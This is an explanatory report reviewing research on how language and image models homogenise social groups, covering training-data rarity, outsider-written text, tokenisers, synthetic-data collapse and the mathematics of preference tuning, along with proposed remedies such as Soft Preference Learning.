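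Wang and colleagues suspect that it arises where outsiders name a group more often than its members do. White people seldom mention their own race, but other people may have reason to mention that they are white. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the likely reason is that outsiders discuss them so much. If this is right, the amount of text about a group matters less than the share its own members wrote.

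Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers somewhat closer to those of real Black participants. This is probably because online text often comes with its author's name but rarely states the author's race. There were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama 2, and names helped less for White men and women. Names can't help much with groups they don't identify, such as people with impaired vision.

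Raising the temperature was less useful. GPT-4's answers became more varied as the setting rose from 1.0 to 1.4, but at 1.4 they turned into nonsense. Only the measure of unusual wording reached the human level at that setting, and it did so because of the nonsense.

Some researchers list many identities in their prompts to collect a wider range of answers. Wang and colleagues tested this use separately and found that every model could reach its widest range without race, gender, age or disability. Random personal details usually gave the widest range, and star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types did well on Wizard Vicuna. Identity labels also produced clichés, such as Llama 2 beginning most of its answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl".

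### Evidence from 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between Black and White Americans on a model released in 2026, but recent papers confirm the general loss of variety. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated respondents kept, on average, only about 24% of the standard deviation of real answers in the World Values Survey. The loss was smaller on a topic known to be controversial, attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, where the simulated answers kept about 70%.

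*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) compared the word associations that people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, made when shown abstract art and inkblots. The models' associations were less varied than people's for all ten groups, which included men and women, Republicans and Democrats, and city and country people. The study did not cover race.

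The differences between groups in the models' answers depended on how the researchers phrased the task. When the models answered in the role of a Republican or a Democrat, a classifier guessed the party correctly 50 to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the models predicted how Republicans and Democrats would answer, the classifier was right 72 to 90% of the time. When people made the same predictions, it was right 57 to 65% of the time, and when they answered for themselves, it did no better than chance. A model's answers can therefore make two groups look nearly identical in one task and exaggerate the difference between them in another.

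*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in a large US survey, but 60 to 69% among simulated respondents. The paper describes the simulated population as a caricature in which group membership determines opinion. It rejects the common worry that models "flatten" groups, using "flatten" to mean what this report calls merging.

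Flattening alone could produce most of that result. If a model reproduced the average gap between political camps exactly but kept only 24% of the standard deviation within each camp, only about 6% of the variance within camps would remain, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. Political views would then explain about 66% of the variation. Flattening alone can't explain the paper's figures on confidence in banks, where the share explained by political views rose from 1.5% to as much as 67%. It would raise that share only to about 21%, so the model must also have exaggerated the difference between the camps.

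Simulated racial differences are also unreliable. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared simulated and real Americans' taste in music. The simulations inflated the racial difference for reggae about ninefold, roughly halved the one for gospel, reversed the one for pop, and produced one for electronic music that the real data lacked. These figures measure differences between groups, not variation within them.

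Newer models don't necessarily rely less on such associations. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and measured how strongly traits such as ethnicity and gender predicted social class, education, occupation and interests. On average, the links were weakest in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and among the strongest in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Strong links can make invented people of the same ethnicity more alike, but the study did not measure that.

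### Low status and rarity

Lee and colleagues speculate that scarce training data may cause the racial gap, because a model with more examples of a group can describe it in more ways. They could not check this because GPT-3.5's training data is not public. The idea also fits poorly with the groups they studied. Black Americans are a minority of the US population, but a vast amount has been written about their history, music and politics, much of it by Black authors. The label "White American man" may well be rarer in writing than "African American man".

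The other cause Lee and colleagues propose is stereotypes about low-status groups. Status is hard to separate from rarity because size, status and power usually go together. Guinote and colleagues mention an exception, White people in apartheid South Africa, who were a minority with both status and power. Women are the opposite exception, since they make up half the population but Lee and colleagues class them as the subordinate gender. The gap between women and men was only about a ninth of the gap between African and White Americans. Low status alone may therefore have little effect, although sexism and racism differ in too many ways for one comparison to settle the matter. It would help to compare India's Parsis, a small but prosperous community, with an equally small but poor one. If a model gave both groups equally little variety, rarity would be the likelier cause.

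None of the main studies of homogeneity bias includes an ethnic group with a small population. Lee and colleagues chose some of the largest groups in the United States and left out Native Americans, for whom they expect the bias to be stronger.

The classroom stories that Vassel and colleagues studied offer some evidence of how models treat Native Americans, though only 47 of the 150,000 stories mentioned them, or about one in 3,200. In more than three-quarters of the 47, Native Americans were a historical subject that someone else was studying. In one, for instance, a star pupil wrote sympathetic essays about displaced Native Americans. Among the remaining stories, at most 11, those about Native students in science and technology overwhelmingly treated their success as an exception. One described a boy in Chicago who defied stereotypes, won a national economics competition and went to Harvard.

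This is evidence of stereotyping and omission. The omission is somewhat uncertain because a story can have a Native American hero without using the words "Native American", and the prompts gave no reason to state anyone's ethnicity. It is not a test of flattening, because 11 stories are too few to measure variety and none of the prompts asked for a Native American student.

A model might describe the members of a group as varied even if it rarely saw that group in training. If it has few associations for the word "Hopi", for example, it could write about Hopi people much as it writes about Americans in general. Its stories would then be varied enough to pass a test of homogeneity bias, but they would contain little that was specifically Hopi.

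## Why would a group that is rare in the data lose its distinct features?

A model trained on little text about a people can fill the gap with what it learned about similar peoples, even without preference tuning. Studies that count mentions in training data support this explanation for nationalities and for individual facts, but nobody seems to have run the same test on small peoples within a country. Vague captions, descriptions by outsiders and tools that handle small languages badly probably contribute too, and collecting more text of the same kind would not fix all of these problems.

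### Borrowing from similar groups

Statisticians often have to estimate something about a group from very few examples. One standard remedy, partial pooling, combines the group's own data with data from the wider category it belongs to:

estimate = w × (group's average) + (1 − w) × (category's average), with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of examples of the group, and k sets how heavily the estimate depends on the category. With k = 100, a group with 10,000 examples has a weight w of 0.99, while a group with 20 examples has a w of 0.17.

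Suppose 60% of the River people and 30% of the Hill people answer yes, as before, and the average for their category is 45%. With 10,000 examples from each group, the estimates would average about 59.9% and 30.1%. With 20 examples from each, they would average 47.5% and 42.5%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 5. This is merging, and it happens even though every example is accurate. It isn't flattening, because an estimate of 47.5% still shows the River people as divided on the question.

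Pooling is often sensible because a sample of 20 people gives an imprecise estimate for a whole population. An estimate from 20 River answers would typically be off by 11 points. If the category's average were 55%, pooling would cut the typical error to about 4.5 points. If the average were 45%, pooling would raise the error slightly, to 12.6 points. In this example, pooling helps as long as the true River percentage is within about 13 points of the category's average.

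The best k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. A k of 100 suits yes-or-no questions on which groups typically differ from their category by about 5 percentage points. A learner that used the best k would make smaller errors on average across groups, but it would do worst on small groups that are very unlike their neighbours.

The formula only illustrates what can happen when a model uses the same parameters for every group, so that text about one group also changes the model's predictions about others. Language models don't calculate this formula, and nobody knows what value of k would describe them.

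In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a small real model. They trained an English model further on Persian text, after removing every sentence that named the subject of a test question. The test covered 500 facts, with five answer options for each. In the English training text, the Persian-related subjects appeared a median of 284 times, compared with about 196,000 for globally known ones.

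When the wrong options were close alternatives, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, the model got 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English. Guessing would give 20%. It got 60.6% of the other facts right. Oji and colleagues then looked at how many of the facts that the model knew in English it could also answer in Persian:

| Wrong options | Globally known subjects | Persian-related subjects |
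|---|---|---|
| Close alternatives | 41.5% | 25.0% |
| Random alternatives | 48.7% | 55.2% |

A Persian name apparently led the model to an Iranian city, but the wrong one. The model kept the broad category but lost the finer distinction, as one would expect from pooling.

The 25.0% figure is weak because 21.1% of 114 Persian-related facts is only about 24 facts. The original English model, which had no Persian training, also did better on Persian-related subjects when the alternatives were random (44.2% versus 31.8%), so superficial features of the answer options may explain part of the reversal.

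### Counting mentions in training data

The most direct test of the rarity claim compares how often something appears in a training corpus with what the model gets right about it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, but most appeared far less. Most small peoples within a country are presumably mentioned even less often.

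In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% to above 55%. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

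The researchers also trained a model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. The second model trained on 30% less text, which may explain a little of the drop, but the frequency of relevant documents very probably causes much of the difference in accuracy.

Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy. This supports the earlier point that Thanksgiving stories can name the Wampanoag thousands of times without mentioning what Wampanoag people cook today. Adding another general web corpus might not help much either, because the counts for the same questions were closely correlated across five corpora (0.87 to 0.97).

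One reason is that models partly forget a fact between its appearances in training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that a model gives a fact a higher probability each time it appears, then loses part of that gain as it trains on other text. If a fact appears only at long intervals, the gains may never accumulate.

The closest test of what a model learns about a people's customs, rather than trivia, comes from Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They used OLMo-7B, a base model with public training data, to complete sentences such as one about what a Japanese neighbour probably likes to eat at dinner. For each of 110 nationalities, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing. They then searched the training data for documents that linked each food or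 garment to each nationality. They counted an item as "memorised" for a nationality if that link was much stronger than the item's links to other nationalities.

Nationalities that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For 65 of the 110 nationalities, the model produced no memorised garment. Items that the model gave to at least half of all nationalities, such as chicken or jeans, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses.

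Another 11% of food responses and 4% of clothing responses used an item the model had memorised for a different nationality, such as a kimono for a South Korean. For food, this happened more often to nationalities with fewer relevant documents (correlation −0.52). The borrowed items tended to come from nationalities with many documents. The model was therefore merging groups toward better-covered ones, and it had received no instruction or preference tuning.

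However, these figures probably overstate the effect. The method classed biryani as Indian, so it counted a Pakistani neighbour eating biryani as a borrowing, although the dish is popular in Pakistan too. It also classed the hijab as Iranian, so a Saudi woman in a hijab counted as a borrowing. When several countries share an item, the method tends to assign it to the country with the most documents, which creates part of the correlation. The kimono is a real error, and an answer such as jeans is often true but gives no information about the nationality.

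The model may have learned some of the missing items without producing them. At each step, Li and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and only from as many of those as were needed to reach 95% of the probability. This could exclude a local dish that the model had learned but assigned a low probability.

### Captions that name only the category

An image model learns nothing about the word "Wampanoag" from a photograph captioned "Native American", but the photograph adds to the model's generic picture of Native Americans. If 950 of 1,000 photographs of Wampanoag people have that caption, the model can learn what sets the Wampanoag apart only from the other 50.

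Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that Stable Diffusion needs between 200 and 600 training images of a face or art style before it can produce a recognisable version. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions named a person or style showed it, so the model would need about 330 to 1,000 such captioned images. A group's clothes, homes and faces vary much more than one celebrity's face, so learning them would presumably take more images.

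The number of training examples a model needs also varies by concept. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) reports that only about half of Stable Diffusion's pictures of rare classes were recognisably correct, although many of those classes had appeared thousands of times in training. The paper's hypothesis is that the model can generate a rare concept correctly from some patterns of starting noise but not from others.

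The number of usable captions also depends on where people live and what language they write in. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) looked for places mentioned in captions about 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large image datasets. Among English captions that named a place, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore discards much of the labelled material about South America.

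Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the number of pictures of a country and how varied those pictures were. Extra pictures could therefore help a model distinguish a country from its neighbours while still covering only a narrow range of life there.

Captions can also be more specific for some countries than for others. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024) examined VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people, and found that its captions gave culture-specific information for American and Australian money but not for Japanese or Arabic currencies. A model can't learn what yen look like from a photograph captioned only "a banknote", even though the caption is correct.

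Text models have no separate captions, but broad terms cause a similar problem. An article that attributes a custom to "Native Americans" doesn't show which nation practises it. Missing labels also make the rarity claim harder to test. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) points out that corpora labelled only by language can't show which region's culture they contain. The project adds country labels based on web addresses, but these would not separate the Wampanoag from other people in the United States.

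### Descriptions by outsiders

A model may learn about a group mainly from what outsiders write. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for the outsiders' voices described earlier. They also note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures pass on more by speech than in writing.

A group can also lose its distinct features when most of the text about it comes from outsiders who misjudge it. Unlike the effect of rarity, this may not shrink with more data. Suppose 60% of the River people would answer yes to a question, compared with 30% of the Hill people. Outsiders write 90% of the text about the River people and wrongly put their figure at 30% too. The River people write the other 10% and give the true figure. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would answer yes for the River people 33% of the time. Ten times as much text in the same proportions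 would leave the figure at 33%, but adding more text by River people would raise it.

Researchers could separate the two causes by training one model on extra text written by members of a small group and another on the same amount of text about the group written by outsiders. If scarcity alone were the problem, both models should improve.

### Tokenisers and language filters

To build a tokeniser, developers usually find the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text and give each its own token. Common English words often become a single token, while a word from a small language may be split into several fragments with no meaning of their own, and the model has to learn the word from that sequence. The same number of tokens therefore contains fewer words in the small language than in English.

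Madhusudan and colleagues suggest this is one reason models favour northern and central Indian customs. They cite earlier research that found billions of tokens of Hindi in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but 10 to 100 times less text in languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. Poor tokenisation makes the little text that exists less useful. They didn't test whether a better tokeniser would change which customs a model describes.

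Filters can remove rare material before training starts. Developers use automatic tools to identify the language of each page and discard text that looks like spam or gibberish. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on low-resource communities, that automated curation may remove authentic but unusual language. The concern is reasonable because a page that mixes two languages or uses a non-standard spelling can look like bad data. However, the paper doesn't measure how much text communities lose this way.

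Neither problem explains why a model would have little knowledge of a people even in English. The study of Igbo culture described earlier found that models had poor knowledge of it in both English and Igbo. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models did worse in non-Western languages but often had more knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain. All three Asian countries, though, are widely written about in English. If most writing about a group is in its own language, a bad tokeniser or a filter that removes too much text could reduce a model's knowledge of the group as well as its fluency in the language.

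Adding languages to a dataset helps to some extent. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag text for its cultural content and the places it described. As they added languages to each dataset, the number of different places kept rising, but the share of text with cultural content levelled off. The finding about places is more reliable, because the tagger agreed with human reviewers much more closely on place than on culture. However, covering more places does not guarantee enough text about any one of them.

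### Does the loss function cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to loss functions such as cross-entropy, which they say reward the more likely output and so discourage varied answers. The mathematics doesn't support this part of their argument.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If a share p of the River people's texts say yes, and the model gives yes a probability q, the average loss is:

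loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

With p = 0.6, the loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6, 0.98 when q is 0.9 and 1.85 when q is 0.99. It becomes infinite when q is 1, meaning the model predicts that everyone says yes. More generally, cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model and the data. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss therefore penalises a model that gives too little probability to the minority of River people who say no.

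Base models often give widely spread answers, which would be surprising if the training loss itself flattened the differences between groups. The cause must be limited data, limited capacity, later tuning, or the way software samples the answers (at a low temperature, for example). The results from Wang and colleagues can't show otherwise, because none of the four models they tested was a plain base model. Even the "uncensored" one had been trained further on conversations.

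The loss does affect which distinctions a model learns first. A model that answered 45% for both peoples would have an extra loss of about 0.045 on each River answer, compared with a model that had learned the true 60%. If only one prediction in a million were about this question, learning the difference would reduce the average loss by 0.000000045. A model with limited capacity can reduce its average loss more by learning almost anything else, so distinctions between rare groups are among those it can lose with the least increase in loss.

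A model's average loss can also fall while its recall of facts gets worse. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a billion-parameter model trained 100 times on the same documents. Its perplexity, a measure based on the average loss, fell and then levelled off, while its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Normal training repeats documents far less often, so the collapse may be unusually severe. The paper also found that how often a place or person appeared in the training data was the best predictor of whether a model learned about it, and that there were some rare ones that none of the models ever learned.

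If capacity were the main limit, larger models should keep more distinctions. Kandpal and colleagues did find that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that they expected good results only at around a quadrillion parameters. That extrapolation used models from 2022, so it is a poor guide to how many parameters a current model would need. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes continuing failures on rare and cultural knowledge despite better average performance.

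*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) found that, for several kinds of prompt that specified no culture, a larger model named almost exclusively non-Haitian people, places and other items, while a medium-sized one named Haitian ones more consistently. But when the larger model did give Haitian answers, they were more varied. It may have learned more about Haiti and still defaulted to Haitian answers less often. If so, extra capacity would not correct that default.

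### Training on AI-written text

Developers increasingly train models on web pages that earlier models wrote. Researchers use the term model collapse for the gradual loss of quality and variety that can follow. (This differs from mode collapse, which happens within a single model.)

Rare material can disappear even if each model learns the exact proportions of its training data. Suppose that two documents in a large corpus mention a Hill wedding custom, and a model trained on that corpus writes a new one of the same size. The new corpus has about a 14% chance of omitting the custom. If each new corpus trains the next model, the custom has a 54% chance of vanishing within five rounds, and it cannot return without outside text. A custom in 100 documents would almost certainly survive all five rounds. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens would speed up the loss.

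Jarvis and colleagues review experiments in which repeated training on synthetic data made outputs less varied and removed rare examples first. The most dramatic failures often come from replacing all human text with synthetic text in every round, which they call unrealistic. Developers normally keep the older human text, but Jarvis and colleagues cite work in which even about 1% synthetic data reduced the benefit of larger datasets. They also cite an estimate that AI had generated roughly 30% of the internet by 2025.

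Jarvis and colleagues predict that this will hurt small communities most, because their material is already rare and they can't easily afford to collect more. They did not test this prediction by training a model on a community's text, and they acknowledge that the real situation may be better than small experiments and theoretical models suggest. They also point to research on how people pass on artificial languages, in which learners over several generations could forget the differences between closely related items. If models behave similarly, they would merge similar communities as well as flatten each one's distinct features.

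*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) considers how AI could affect Hakka, a Chinese language that has declined in Taiwan. If AI tools work badly in Hakka, speakers may use another language for more tasks and write less Hakka for later models to learn from. If the tools write fluent but standardised Hakka, schools and websites may reuse that text, and local vocabulary and dialects could become rarer in later training data. A larger Hakka corpus would not prevent this loss of variety if most of it came from one dialect or from official documents.

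Chang presents these as propositions for others to test. The nearest evidence comes from research on more than 880,000 texts. When language models rewrote the texts, they kept the main content but reduced variation in style and weakened signs of the writers' identities. Chang says this doesn't show that the same happens to Hakka. Speakers could correct the models' text or keep writing their own, and good tools might lead people to write more Hakka without making it much more uniform.

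## How can preference tuning narrow what a model says?

Preference tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into near-certainty in a model's answers. This results from the goal developers set for the tuning, so more data or computing power would not prevent it. The effect on a small minority group depends largely on whether raters can recognise an accurate portrayal of that group. No published study seems to have tested directly whether they can.

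### The objective and its solution

If the only goal of RLHF were a high score from the reward model, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the plain objective. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. For each prompt, the tuning tries to maximise:

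average reward − λ × Σ new(y) ln[new(y) / base(y)]

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Base(y) is the answer's probability before preference tuning, although by then most models have already had instruction tuning.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires reward(y) − λ ln[new(y) / base(y)] to be the same for every answer, which gives:

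new(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y) / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when we compare two answers:

new odds = base odds × exp(reward gap / λ)

DPO aims for the same solution.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible before tuning keeps a probability above zero. But that probability can still be so low, such as one in a million, that the model almost never gives the answer.

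### How 60% of raters become 98% of answers

Developers usually fit reward models to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share p of raters who prefer the first of two answers depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

reward gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Suppose the base model gives two answers equal odds and 60% of raters prefer the first. The reward gap is ln(60/40), or ln 1.5. With λ = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(10 × ln 1.5), which is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model then gives the first answer about 98% of the time.

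*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version, in which an answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its base probability times p^(1/λ). The paper reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a model would give the preferred answer if the base odds were equal.

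| λ | 52% of raters prefer it | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only when λ is 1. Setting λ to 0.1 has the same effect as counting their preference ten times. Recruiting more raters would give a more precise estimate of the split, but the tuning would still exaggerate it.

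In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for rewards of any kind. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, a λ of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. The title overstates the result, since some settings keep several good answers likely. In the abstract of the later conference version, they claim only that common settings "tend to" concentrate probability on one high-reward region.

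Real training can narrow a model even more than the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the two answers should have kept their original proportions. But with the ordinary objective, every run except one ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. This is probably because each training step uses a limited sample of answers, so the less common one gets fewer chances to earn a reward.

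Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and says that the penalty only opposes the collapse. The formula supports the second explanation, because a larger λ means less narrowing. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty is awkwardly designed, because one weight controls both how varied the answers are and how close the model stays to its starting point. Raising λ to 1 would therefore also hold back the improvements that developers want.

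### The choice of raters

The same formula can erase the difference between two groups' answers or widen it, depending on who rates the answers. Suppose a model starts with the correct rates of yes answers, 60% for the River people and 30% for the Hill people, and λ is 0.1. If each people rates the answers given in its own name, and each rater prefers the answer they would give, yes rises to 99% for the River people and falls to 0.01% for the Hill people. Tuning has removed nearly all the disagreement within each people and widened the gap between them from 30 percentage points to about 99.

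Now suppose one panel of outsiders rates the answers for both peoples, and 60% of the panel prefers yes in each case. The model's share of yes answers rises to 99% for the River people and 96% for the Hill people. The gap between the two peoples shrinks from 30 points to about 3, so the tuning has removed most of the difference between them as well as reducing the variation within each.

*Jury Duty* found that raters from different cultures largely agreed on what generated pictures showed, but their evaluations of those pictures were essentially uncorrelated across cultures (−0.12). If a developer tuned a model on the pooled preferences of two such groups, with 60% of the raters from one group and each group always preferring its own favourite, the model would give the larger group's favourite 98% of the time.

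### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a bias that can narrow a model even when several answers are equally good. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore favour familiar wording without meaning to. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

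reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α × ln base(y)

The base model's probability serves as a measure of familiarity, because the model learned to predict a huge amount of human writing. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

new(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(usefulness(y) / λ)

Among equally useful answers, the tuning raises the base odds to a power above 1. If α equals λ, the power is 2, so two answers with a base split of 80 to 20 go from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 to 6.

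Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. In other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

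These results are good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but familiarity may not be the only reason. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer answers may also be more probable. The size of the effect on a tuned model is even less certain, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token. With λ = 0.1, their α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7 if used directly. If they averaged over the answer's tokens, the equivalent α for a 100-token answer is only 0.0057, and the power is about 1.06.

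### Predictions for a rarely seen people

A model can learn a fairly accurate picture of a large people from its training data but only a composite for a small one. Suppose the base model portrays the large people accurately in 80% of its outputs and the small people in 20%, and produces a composite in the rest. Suppose also that raters favor typical outputs but otherwise consider them all equally good. If this bias gives a power of 2, so that tuning squares the probability of each portrayal and rescales the results to sum to 1, the same bias raises accuracy to 94% for the large people and lowers it to 6% for the small one.

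If raters can't tell the difference and have no bias, they will choose at random. Both portrayals then get the same reward, and the formula leaves the small people's accurate share at 20%. (The experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that actual training might still drift toward the composite.)

A few knowledgeable raters could change the result. The table assumes that λ = 0.1, that starting accuracy is 20%, and that members of the small minority group always choose the accurate portrayal.

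| Raters | Share choosing the accurate portrayal | Accurate outputs after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who choose at random | 50% | 20% |
| 10% members, and outsiders who choose at random | 55% | 65% |
| Outsiders, of whom 60% prefer the composite | 40% | 0.4% |
| 10% members, and outsiders of whom 60% prefer the composite | 46% | 5% |

Preference tuning could therefore undo merging if outsiders simply knew little about the group, because it would amplify the small but consistent influence of the group's members. But even a mild preference among outsiders for the familiar would cancel that benefit. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly, which is optimistic for a group that appears in very few comparisons.

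This is a prediction, but some evidence suggests that outsiders do prefer familiar portrayals. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), some participants said they preferred stereotypical features in generated pictures. Workshop participants in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) warned that outsiders might mistake harmful stereotypes of the participants' countries for accurate portrayals. Few raters outside Central Asia would likely object to the outfit mentioned earlier that mixed Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian dress.

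Reward models can add their own errors. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. Reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and they frequently gave the White Mainstream English versions higher scores. This shows that a reward model can favour the dominant group's version of the same content, although the study found bias against a dialect rather than a failure to recognise a composite.

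*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored cultural answers inconsistently across languages, and suggests that the cause is the mix of languages in the models' original training data. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it may contain as little information about a small minority group as the model it is supposed to correct.

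*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) comes closest to testing the prediction. Each item pairs a picture that matches a description with one that looks more typical but is wrong. People judged 900 of these pairs, including 300 about demographic groups. However, the purpose was to check automatic metrics, and the people judging were instructed not to favour a picture for being common or typical, which is the habit that matters here.

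To test this directly, researchers could show ordinary raters pairs of pictures of a named small minority group, one accurate and one composite, without such a warning, and have members of that group judge the same pairs. The researchers could then tune one copy of a model on each set of choices. If the prediction is right, the copy tuned on the ordinary raters' choices should produce more composites.

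### Changing the objective

Several teams have proposed ways to preserve minority preferences during tuning. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) sets the goal of preference matching, which means a model should give each answer as often as raters' preferences imply. The paper requires this only for prompts without a single correct answer.

Slocum and colleagues come close to that goal with Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards varied answers and has its own weight, μ. The other, still weighted by λ, keeps the model from giving answers that the base model found unlikely. The solution becomes:

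new(y) ∝ base(y)^(λ/μ) × p^(1/μ)

Setting μ equal to λ gives the ordinary method. With μ = 1, a 60 to 40 split among raters produces a 60 to 40 split in the outputs if the base odds are equal. In the earlier example where 60% of outsiders prefer the composite, accurate portrayals would make up about 37% of the outputs instead of 0.4%.

The drawback of this improvement is that it could promote nonsense as easily as a rare but accurate detail. With μ = 1 and λ = 0.1, an answer that was a thousand times less likely than another under the base model becomes only half as likely, unless raters mark it down.

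Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on the model Mistral-7B. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at higher sampling temperatures, the usual way to get more variety. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia, and raising its temperature to 1.4 produced fragments of computer code. The best results came from settings between ordinary tuning and full proportionality, since quality eventually fell as diversity rose.

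*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training examples instead of the penalty. It has a model write many answers to each prompt and scores them for quality. DPO normally trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. This method instead trains it to prefer the most unusual of the good answers to the most ordinary of the poor ones, so the model learns that being unusual is not a fault.

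The new method was tested on requests for a random person's first name, birthplace and job, a task in which Llama 3.1 8B had named more than 10% of its people Astrid. It produced up to 45.6% more diversity than DPO, and in a separate task, generating five keywords for a story, it increased diversity by 74.6%. But diversity among the invented people was measured by counting different names, cities and jobs, without comparing them to a real population. A model could therefore score well by inventing odd names while still misrepresenting every small minority group.

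GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold end up equally likely, however rare they were in the base model. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both numbers about equally often. The results were less clear for creative requests to a chat model. The model averaged 4.0 distinct answers before training, 3.9 or 4.0 after ordinary training, and 4.1 or 4.6 after training with two versions of the method, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity in meaning, measured with embeddings, remained lower than before training.

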